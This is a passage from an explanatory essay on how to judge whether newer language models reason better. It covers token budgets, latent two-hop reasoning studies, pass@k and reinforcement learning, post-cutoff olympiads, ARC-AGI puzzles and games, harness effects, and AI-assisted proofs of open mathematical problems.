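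*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made the answers of Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model longer and more accurate. The final score doesn't show whether such a model reasons better at any given length or has only learned to write longer answers.

### Equal budgets

The remedy is to test both models with the same thinking budget, and to do so at several budgets. Suppose a company reports 30% for its old model and 64% for its new one, and an evaluator then tests both with a range of limits on the number of tokens per question:

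| Limit per question | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 12% | 14% |
| 1,000 tokens | 30% | 38% |
| 4,000 tokens | 36% | 52% |
| 16,000 tokens | 37% | 64% |

The company got its 34-point gain by comparing the older model at 1,000 tokens with the newer one at 16,000. At equal token limits, the gain ranges from 2 to 27 points. The newer model is barely better when it answers at once, but it makes much better use of extra time. It also does slightly better with 1,000 tokens than the older one does with 16,000. An evaluator who tested only one limit would have missed how much the gain depends on the limit.

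Evaluators should record how many tokens each model wrote as well as its token limit, because raising the limit to 16,000 changes nothing if a model usually stops after 900. A model that is cut off in the middle of its reasoning can look worse than if it had been asked for a short answer. When two models differ in size, it may be fairer to give them equal compute than equal tokens.

### Combining two facts without writing anything

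In the "answer only" row, the models can't gain anything from longer chains of thought. To produce a token, a model passes information once through a fixed stack of layers, typically 32 in a model with 7 billion parameters and 80 in one with 70 billion. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, concludes that the number of layers limits how many reasoning steps a model can take in one pass.

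Researchers mostly study this with two-hop questions, which require two facts in sequence. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model has to get from the song to Stevie Wonder and from him to his mother, Lula. The question doesn't name Stevie Wonder, who is called the bridge. A model often knows both facts and still gets the combined question wrong. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traces this failure through several earlier studies. Two-hop questions are therefore a small version of the problem of telling recall from reasoning.

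However, a model can answer correctly without following the intended steps. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model is supposed to find her birth year, 1984, and then that year's host, the United States. But her name and "United States" appear together on many web pages, so a model could link them directly. It could also ignore her name and guess a country that often hosts the Olympics.

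Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked inside three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 to measure each hop separately. They used 45,595 questions. For the first hop, they changed a question about the singer of "Thriller" into one about the singer of "Superstition" and checked whether the model's internal state at that point became more favourable to the name Stevie Wonder. For the second hop, they nudged the internal state x in the direction that most increases this recall:

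x′ = x + α × ∇recall(x)

Here recall(x) is the log-probability of the first token of the bridge's name, as read off from x, and α is the size of the nudge. They then checked whether a tiny nudge brought the model's answer closer to its answer for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If it did, the model was using the bridge to find the mother. Chance would give 50% for either hop, and these are the results at the best layer:

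| LLaMA-2 model | First hop | Second hop |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 71% | 64% |
| 13 billion | 72% | 65% |
| 70 billion | 78% | 61% |

Larger models were better at recalling who the singer was, but no better at using that fact to find the singer's mother. This result comes from only one model family. Yang and colleagues say that their method may underestimate what the models can do, because it follows one possible route through the network at a single layer. The method also measures the direction of a small change, so a model could pass both checks and still give the wrong answer.

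The order of the layers offers a partial explanation. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) found that models identify the bridge in their early layers. The paper suggests that many failures happen when a model identifies it too late for the remaining layers to look up the second fact, and reports that feeding the later state back into an earlier layer can correct the answer.

### Removing the shortcuts

In a follow-up, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), Yang, Kassner and colleagues discarded every question whose starting point and answer appeared together in any of the 4.8 billion documents they searched. They also excluded questions a model could still answer without the person's name, and scored each model only on questions for which it knew both facts. Without these precautions, scores were about three times as high.

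GPT-4o answered 7.6% of the remaining questions correctly without written steps and 92.8% with them. The 7.6% depends heavily on the mix of questions. Without written steps, GPT-4o got 84.5% right when the bridge was a country and 5.7% when it was a year. Years are the bridge in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions and countries in only 166, so the average is close to the score for years alone. An even split between the two types would have given about 45%. Yang and colleagues suspect that facts about countries appeared together more often in the models' training data.

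The effect of size was small in percentage points. On questions for which both models had learned the facts, GPT-4o led GPT-4o mini by 6.7 points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro led its smaller version by 2.4. But the gap between the two GPT-4o models would be large in relative terms if GPT-4o did about as well on those questions as it did overall, because GPT-4o mini would then have gotten hardly any of them right.

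Another way to rule out shortcuts is to invent the facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on pairs of statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", with 30 phrasings of each. For 450 of these pairs, the training also included a question combining both facts, to teach the models how to answer such questions. On the other 243 pairs, the models recalled the individual facts perfectly and mostly answered the combined question correctly when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

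The result changed when the researchers invented only one of the facts. They taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked about the creator of that person's favourite language, whom the model knew from pre-training. Over 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly. It knew only about 65% of the real-world facts, so it combined the two in roughly a third of the cases where it could have. No document could have linked the fictional person to the answer, so this is the clearest evidence that a language model can combine separately learned facts without writing out intermediate steps.

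*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) argues that the failures with new facts occur because fine-tuning teaches a model to output a new word without changing its internal state in the middle layers, where the second hop begins. Shi taught three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters changed facts, such as a person's new nationality, and asked questions such as who leads that person's country. The models got about 30% right, compared with 51% to 55% for the same chains with their original facts. When Shi replaced Qwen2.5's internal state at the bridge with the model's own representation of the new country, its accuracy on one form of the questions rose from under 30% to about 55%, which showed that the second hop already worked.

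The 51% to 55% for original facts may include some shortcuts, because Shi didn't filter those questions as Yang and colleagues did. The repair is more convincing, because a remembered link between the person and the old country's leader would have produced a wrong answer.

### Progress between generations

A newer set of questions, from January 2026, shows much faster progress. A typical question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The questions combine largely unrelated facts, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. The set avoids phrases like "the 17th US president", which is so common that a model may treat it as another name for Andrew Johnson. An answer is marked wrong if any text comes before it. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled 99.7% of the single facts and correctly answered 96.8% of the combined questions when it could reason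 in writing, so the questions are sound.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

The filler is the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. It contains no reasoning, but it gives the model more tokens to compute over before answering. Evaluators therefore need to match the thinking budget across models even when a test allows no written steps. Here, Gemini leads Opus 4 by 29 points on two-hop questions with or without the filler, so the comparison between them is unaffected.

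Better knowledge of the individual facts can't explain most of the rise since GPT-4. If GPT-4 knew each fact 80% of the time, it would know both facts for about 64% of the questions. Its 9.7% score would then mean it answered about 15% of those questions correctly, still far below 60%.

Knowledge may explain much more of Gemini's lead over Opus 4. On a subset of questions limited to better-known facts about chemical elements and US states, Opus 4 scored 52% and Gemini 53%. The full set includes many questions about winners of Nobel Prizes and Oscars, whom Gemini may remember more readily. Someone who saw only the full-set scores, 60% for Gemini and 31% for Opus 4, would probably have concluded that Gemini was much better at reasoning. This explanation is tentative because the solved examples in the prompt also changed between the two tests.

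The Gemini figures are somewhat uncertain because Google doesn't let users turn off the model's reasoning. The test worked around this by supplying the start of the answer and marking any response that included reasoning as wrong. Gemini could still have reasoned without the intermediary service passing that text on, which would have inflated its scores. This seems unlikely, since Gemini scored near chance on four-hop questions, which hidden reasoning should have made easy.

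Opus 4 beat its successor, Opus 4.5, on these questions, so a company can release a better product that is worse at combining facts in a single pass. Opus 4.5 may be a smaller model, since it is cheaper to use, but Anthropic doesn't publish sizes.

### Evidence from small models

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion by controlling all of their models' training text. They invented 100,000 people, each with a friend, an enemy, and attributes such as a birthday and an employer. They then trained models with GPT-2's design from scratch on biographies of these people. For some of the people, the "exposed group", the text also included combined facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend. For the rest, it gave only single facts.

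Models trained on single facts alone recalled 97% of them but answered about 1% of two-hop questions. The researchers then tried nine ways of adding combined facts about some of the people to the training data, and afterwards fine-tuned the models on questions about three quarters of those people. With the best mixture, a model answered 76% of two-hop questions about the remaining quarter. Accuracy never rose above 2% for people whose combined facts were not in the training data, although the model trained on the best mixture recalled 82% of the single facts about them. A model with a newer, Llama-style design had almost the same results.

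Even the 76% may be mostly recall. The added text seems to have stated the combined facts outright, so the model could have memorized the friend's birthday as one more fact about the person. Mixtures that always named the friend as an intermediate step didn't help, and no mixture raised accuracy on three-hop questions above 2%. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations for particular people but not a reusable way to combine facts.

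They argue that larger models would fail in the same way, because extra parameters can't replace missing training examples. Their evidence is that models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters all scored 1% on people outside the exposed group, and that earlier work found a similar gap in models of up to 175 billion parameters.

The Scala experiment weakens that argument. Its fictional people had never appeared in any combined context, yet Llama 3 8B could answer some questions about them. A narrower version of the argument might still hold, since Scala itself must have appeared in many such contexts, and the same model failed when the bridge was invented too. But ordinary text also contains thousands of kinds of relation, while these biographies linked people only as friends and enemies. Training on facts combined in many ways more strongly favors learning a general method.

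The flat results from 124 to 774 million parameters are good evidence that knowing two facts doesn't automatically allow a model to combine them, but poor evidence that newer models a hundred times larger can't. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested an easier task, in which the prompt stated the birth years and the links between three people. Even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, the best models scored only about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. If the first signs of this ability appear at that size, nobody should expect to see them at 774 million. Opus 4.5, by contrast, answered two- and three-hop questions perfectly when the prompt supplied tables of the facts and repeated the problem.

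### Counting attempts with pass@k

An evaluator can also spend a budget on repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt independently has a chance p of being right, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@100 of 87%. In practice, researchers don't know p. They collect n attempts, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of k attempts would include at least one of them:

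pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 50%.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Here is an invented example with two problems:

| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
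| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Anyone who asks only once is much better off with the trained model, even though it has lost the ability to solve B.

### Does reinforcement learning add new solutions?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual problems. They compared models from before and after reinforcement learning, with the same prompts and the same limit of 16,384 tokens per attempt on most tests. The trained models did better with one attempt, and the originals caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds. One experiment followed Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters through training and tested it on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on:

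| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but adds no new ones. On a 30-problem contest, the original model solved 23 problems in at least one attempt, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23. However, a distilled model, trained on chains of thought written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1, beat the original at every number of attempts, so pass@k can detect new abilities.

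The pattern is well supported for these models, but it is less uniform than the conclusion suggests. Three of the six training methods the researchers compared scored slightly above the original model's pass@256 on the 821 problems. All six did on MATH-500, although Qwen2.5 had probably memorized part of that test. The claim that the original model could already produce every solution also rests partly on the probability it assigned to the trained model's answers, which the researchers checked on only two problems.

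A model given many attempts is also more likely to reach a correct answer by luck. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes and judged most of it valid. But one answer they print as an example of correct reasoning contains two arithmetic errors. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The original model sets up the right equation, then miscalculates two sums, writing 1,924 instead of 2,024 and 805 instead of 905. Both are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when it subtracts one from the other, and it gets the correct answer of 73. Programming results show the same pattern, and they are less likely to be due to this kind of luck because a program has to pass a series of tests.

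One reply is that the training was too short. *ProRL*, by Mingjie Liu and colleagues (cited in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, 2026), argues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what models can solve. Yue and colleagues left this possibility open. But more training steps alone are unlikely to be enough, because pass@256 in their experiment kept falling as training went on. A longer run would probably also need harder problems or some way to keep the model's attempts varied.

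Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, agree that the scores fall but dispute what this means. During training, a model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the estimated chance of success is 1/8, and pass@256 is already 1 − (7/8)^256, or almost 100%. More training on that problem can barely raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's attempts less varied and so reduce its chances on other problems. In their run, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training problems raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

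They also found that the trained model learned to solve some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, but stopped solving a larger number that the original had solved, so the falling average hid real gains. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the original model's. This is the best evidence against a strict reading of Yue and colleagues' claim.

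A model can fail a problem 256 times and still be able to solve it. If its chance is 0.1% per attempt, it will fail all 256 about 77% of the time. If training raises that chance to 1%, pass@256 goes from 23% to 92%, and the problem appears to be newly solved even though the original model could already solve it occasionally. A useful control would be to give the original model another 256 attempts at the problems it failed and count how many it solves. Only a higher count from the trained model would be a sign of change, and even then pass@k can't distinguish a new solution from one that was very rare before training.

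Two other proposals change the training itself. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a planned sequence of problems can take a model beyond its starting point. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) has the model continue partial solutions written by a weaker one, which leads it to try unfamiliar approaches. This method's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning grows with k. But ordinary reinforcement learning tends to fall behind the starting model at large k, so the method may beat it there and still do worse than the starting model.

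### What the training changes

The latest studies use measures other than pass@k and reach different conclusions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports Yue and colleagues, finding that the training changes which answers a model produces but leaves its internal representation of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) finds that a model can learn the intended strategy for its training problems, then fall back on a fragile substitute when problems are harder and less familiar.

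*LUMOS* (2026) suggests that the answer depends on model size. At 7 billion parameters, a model trained with reinforcement learning scored 74% on unseen word problems and 67% on problems from its training set, which the study interprets as a sign of real reasoning. At 32 billion, the method's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning shrank, and the study attributes the rest to more efficient sampling. Both conclusions are uncertain, because the unseen problems may have been easier and a method has less room to show an advantage when scores are near 90%.

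Much of the dispute is about the word "new". A model that goes from solving an unfamiliar problem 2% of the time to solving it 60% of the time reasons more reliably, even if every step it uses was already available to it. The finding about fragile strategies matters more here than the fall in pass@256, because it concerns whether the added reliability carries over to other problems.

Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on most commercial models because companies rarely release the version from before reinforcement learning. Outsiders can, however, give an older and a newer model many attempts at the same questions, with the same token limit per attempt. If the newer model leads by 20 points with one attempt but by only 2 points with a hundred attempts, most of its gain is in reliability. If it still leads by 20 points with a hundred attempts, it is solving problems that the older model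 almost never solves.

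## Testing on problems without known answers

A model can't remember an answer that nobody had written down when its training data ended. Most of the checks so far used questions whose answers were already on the web, so evaluators had to estimate how much that had helped the model. An evaluator can avoid much of that work by using problems whose answers appeared after the training cutoff, have never been public, or don't exist yet.

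A contest held after the training cutoff is the weakest of these tests, because its problems are new but resemble those of earlier years. A private puzzle set can be a stronger test, because its designers can make the puzzles less familiar. Open research problems are the strongest, because they have no known answer that could have leaked. The ranking is roughly reversed for measuring progress, because a contest uses the same questions and marking scheme for every model, while usually only one system solves a given research problem, under conditions that nobody repeats.

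### Olympiads held after the cutoff

*MathArena* (2025) describes a project that tests models on mathematics competitions as soon as the problems are released. The project had covered about 50 models and 162 problems from seven competitions. It found strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024, whose problems Xu and colleagues later found in a web crawl.

The AIME asks only for a number, so a lucky guess or a remembered value earns full marks. Olympiads ask for proofs. In *Proof or Bluff* (2025), which tested models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), two people independently graded each of the six problems out of seven points. These are the results from four fresh olympiads, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO):

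| Contest | Systems | Score |
|---|---|---|
| USAMO, March 2025 | Best models at the time | Near zero |
| IMO, July 2025 | Best public models | Just under 40% |
| IMO, July 2025 | Unreleased models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 83% (35 of 42 points) |
| USAMO, March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 95% |
| USAMO, March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% |
| USAMO, March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% |
| IMO, July 2026 | Systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu | 100% (42 of 42 points) |

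The USAMO figures come from Enterprise DNA, a training company that reported MathArena's results. The 35-point scores from 2025 come from Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). RedNote is the English name of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026) reports the perfect scores of both Chinese companies.

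Leaked questions can't explain the 2026 IMO scores. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), the AI companies received the problems only after the human contestants had taken the exam, and the IMO organizers graded the answers. Xiaohongshu said the rules banned human help during the test.

The size of the models' improvement is harder to judge. At the IMO, the rise from 35 to 42 points is worth one problem, and the two years had different problems. Five human contestants had perfect scores in 2025 and seven in 2026, so the later paper probably wasn't much easier for the strongest contestants, though these are very small numbers.

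Both the questions and the graders changed between the 2025 and 2026 USAMO evaluations. People marked the proofs in 2025, and a jury of three language models marked them in 2026. A lenient jury could have inflated the 2026 scores, but this one gave Claude Opus 4.6 only 47%, so leniency can hardly explain a rise from near zero to 95%. A cleaner comparison would give the 2025 models the 2026 problems, which are also new to them, and have the same jury mark their answers.

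Even a large rise in proof scores may come from a modest improvement in ability. In a commentary on the 2025 IMO, Epoch AI argues that OpenAI's o3-mini already had much of the "raw material" for many of that year's USAMO problems, although no model did well on them at first. Google's Gemini Deep Think later solved one of these problems, which was fairly hard. On this view, earlier models were already close to having the ability behind Deep Think's olympiad results. This fits the earlier arithmetic on whole-answer scoring, since a proof with one bad step earns few points.

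Epoch AI puts problems from the AIME, the USAMO and the IMO on one difficulty scale, using ratings by problem-solving enthusiasts and by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. When GPT-5 was new, public models solved more than 95% of problems rated 5 or below, and GPT-5 solved more than 67% of those rated 6 to 7. An evaluator can use such a scale to compare models tested on different contests, if the problems that are hard for people are also hard for models.

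Olympiads are now too easy to separate the strongest systems. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 IMO problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot, and reported that all four got a perfect score of 42. But Moonshot's system, Kimi K3, scored 60.4% on the second edition of ARC that same month, 30 points behind Claude Opus 5.

Testing a model on a new contest also does not rule out that it was trained on similar problems. Olympiad problems draw on well-documented techniques, and a company can train its model on decades of past contests.

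### ARC-AGI and its private puzzles

Every puzzle in ARC-AGI (the full name of Chollet's ARC) has its own rule, which is meant to limit the value of practice. In 2020 the best competition entry solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5%, largely by training its model further on each puzzle's examples before answering.

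The second edition, released in March 2025, requires longer chains of rules. A typical puzzle takes people about 300 seconds, compared with 30 in the first edition. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5% on the first edition and 95.8% on the second by November 2026.

No model could have looked up the private answers, but the private puzzles were similar to the published ones. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, describes how a developer could exploit this similarity. A model invents new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, most private puzzles would closely resemble a puzzle in the training data. The foundation believes something like this happened with both editions, by accident or on purpose. It cites Gemini's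 unprompted use of ARC's colour code as evidence.

A private puzzle set doesn't guarantee that a high score reflects broad ability, either. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters and no pre-training, which learns only from the puzzle it is given. It solves 20% of the evaluation puzzles in the first edition without any memorized web data, but it can't do anything else.

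### Games without instructions

The third edition, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to experiment. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game has several levels, and the later levels build on the earlier ones.

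The foundation published 25 of the games and kept 110 private. It made the private games harder and gave them few mechanics in common with the public ones. To check that two games were different enough, it tested whether a single program could solve both and be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too alike. Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two had to finish it.

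The score depends on how many actions a player needs. With h for the number that a good human player took on a level and a for the number that the model took,

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

A model that needs ten times as many actions as the person scores 1% for that level. Later levels count for more, so a model that finishes only the first two levels of a five-level game, at human speed, scores 20%.

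At release, the scores of four leading models ranged from 0.10% to 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives their successors 0.43% and 0.18%. Scores then rose very quickly, as OpenAI's models show:

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.2% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
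| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The scoring rule could exaggerate such a rise. A model that finished every level with three times as many actions as a person would score 11%, and one that matched the person would score 100%. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a leading model has worked out how a game works, it usually finishes in about as many actions as people do. The newer models' higher scores therefore seem to come mostly from working out more of the games.

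### The harness problem

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. In ARC Prize's standard harness, only the notes a model writes carry over from one move to the next. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for its own models.

Many news reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a gain of 92 points. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. With the standard harness for both, the gain is 55 points, so the adapter accounts for the other 37.

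The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had clearly been held back by its settings. OpenAI tripled its score by changing two of them. In one game OpenAI cites, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol finished all six levels with the new settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet's rule for such cases. He accepts general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the benchmark, but rejects a harness that contains knowledge of the benchmark.

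Good evidence supports the second half of that rule. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested those harnesses on the rest. On a variant of one game, a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. Most of the skill in the first result came from the people who designed the harness.

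GPT-6 Astra's results at different reasoning settings are odder:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, a bigger thinking budget usually helps a lot, although the "none" setting beats "low". With the adapter, the budget hardly matters. When reasoning is switched off, the adapter should have little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of its benefit may come from giving the model a better record of the game so far. Comparing two models with the same thinking budget but different harnesses could still be very misleading.

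### How much the games reveal about reasoning

The foundation can't inspect a closed model's training data, so it can't tell whether OpenAI trained GPT-6 on thousands of imitations of the 25 public games, which had been available for five months by then. Such training should help less than it did with the grid puzzles, because the private games use different mechanics, but a model could still learn general habits for exploring small grid worlds.

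The notes Astra wrote during play support a more generous reading. ARC Prize found that it invented a compact shorthand for each game, recording where objects were, how they affected one another and which actions to take in what order. In another harness, where it could also run code, it wrote a navigation program for a maze game, then added rules for combat and moving guards as it met them. It also checked its predictions against what happened. One would expect this from a system working out rules it hasn't seen before. With the adapter, at the maximum setting, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

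The 55-point gain on the standard harness took less than two months and came on games the models had not seen. It is probably the best public evidence of recent improvement on unfamiliar problems, even if some of the gain came from practice. Other companies' models made similar progress. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%.

ARC Prize itself doesn't consider the games proof of general intelligence. The games' rules never change and every game has a definite solution, which isn't true of most real work. Somebody also had to know each solution to build the game.

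### When "open" only meant "not found"

Evaluators who test models on unsolved research problems don't have to keep the answers secret, but they do have to check that nobody has already solved the problems. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced in a post that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and had made progress on eleven others. Weil deleted the post after Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, called it "a dramatic misrepresentation". On Bloom's site, "open" meant that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found the answers in existing papers.

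Finding those papers was useful, because some were obscure or described the problem in different terms. But it was retrieval, and the training cutoff did not prevent this because the model could search the web. Before crediting a model with a new proof, an evaluator should have specialists search for an earlier one and check what the model could read while it worked.

### Proofs from 2026

This explanation can't apply to the best-known results of 2026, because mathematicians had studied those problems so closely that they would have known of any existing solution.

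In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, as the number of such pairs does on a suitably scaled square grid. The model proved that some arrangements have more such pairs than he thought possible. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

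A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Anthropic's model Fable, appeared in July. The conjecture concerns functions that use only polynomials to turn a list of n numbers into another list of n numbers. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial function can undo the first. The counterexample shows that this is false when n is three or more. Anyone can check it by calculating the determinant and showing that two different inputs give the same output. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that it was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

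On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Alpöge worked on it with Claude and guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks. A 76,000-line version followed five days after the release, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with computer checks.

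### What a new proof rules out

None of these systems could have recalled a finished answer, but they could have recalled techniques from the literature and combined them into a new proof. Human mathematicians also work this way, and it counts as reasoning if reasoning means combining known steps so that they work on a new case. A proof is weaker evidence of reasoning when it closely follows one existing paper, which specialists can check by reading both.

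Large-scale search is a more serious alternative. With enough attempts, and a program that can recognize a correct proof, even a system that rarely succeeds will probably find one. Checking each step separately helps even more. If a proof has 20 steps and the system finds each step in one try out of ten, its chance of getting the whole proof right in a single attempt is 1 in 10²⁰. If a checker confirms each step before the system goes on to the next, the system will need about 200 tries at individual steps on average.

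This calculation assumes that the system already knows which 20 steps to aim for, and finding that plan is often the hard part. Tao's remark about the Jacobian counterexample suggests that blind search would have failed. But a system can combine good guesses with a great deal of checking. In Kambhampati's view, models retrieve plausible first guesses and need an outside checker to pick the good ones. Someone who shares that view could accept all three results without changing their mind about what the model can do on its own.

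The credit therefore belongs to a whole system, which for the Riemann hypothesis included a professional mathematician who chose the approach and a language that caught every mistake. Outsiders can't tell how far Claude would have got with a less expert partner. An evaluator could learn more by giving an older model the same partner, tools and computing time.

### Why one proof can't measure growth

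A proof shows that a system has an ability. To show how much that ability grew, an evaluator also needs to know how often each model fails, and companies rarely announce failures. If a company's old model solves two of 400 open problems and its new model solves six of 1,200, the company has three times as many results to announce, but both models solved 0.5% of the problems they tried.

The size of the achievement is also a poor guide to how much a model's reasoning has improved, because small changes in accuracy per step greatly affect the chance of completing a long proof. At 99% accuracy per step, a model would almost never complete a 1,000-step proof, but at 99.9% it would do so 37% of the time.

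Success on a famous problem doesn't predict other scores very well, either. GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks, yet it scored 7.8% on the games in ARC-AGI-3. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team thinks the Riemann proof and success at the games draw on the same skills, such as planning, memory and exploration. That may be right, and the harness explains part of Sol's low score, but anyone who predicted that score from Sol's mathematics in July would have been far off.

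To compare two models on open problems, an evaluator would have to choose the problems before either model starts, give both models the same harness and budget, and report every attempt. The problems would need to vary widely in difficulty, because the test can't distinguish two models that both solve nothing or everything. An evaluator can also try an older model on a problem that a newer one has just solved. This is a fair test if the older model's training data ends before the solution appeared and the model has no web access. Later models can't take the same test, because their training data will probably include the solution.

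## A complete comparison worked through with numbers

This study and its results are invented. An evaluator wants to know whether a company's newer language model reasons better than its older one, or has mainly improved on familiar kinds of problems. The evaluator has 1,000 word problems, all written after both models' training cutoffs, so neither model could have memorized them.

Half of the problems are familiar ones about money, dates and distances, and the web contains many like them. The other 500 have invented rules, such as a calendar with months of unusual lengths, and a search of public web text found few close matches. The invented rules made these problems harder, so the writers added steps to the familiar problems until volunteers solved 70% of each kind.

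Problems that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, compared question writers' difficulty labels for a graduate-level science test with the results of 22 language models and found only a weak relationship. Results from actual solvers are better evidence of difficulty than writers' labels, but they still match problems only approximately.

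### Writing the plan first

Evaluators from nine countries and the European Union recommend defining what a test measures before running it, in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). They also consider it best practice to settle the method before collecting any data. The evaluator writes this plan:
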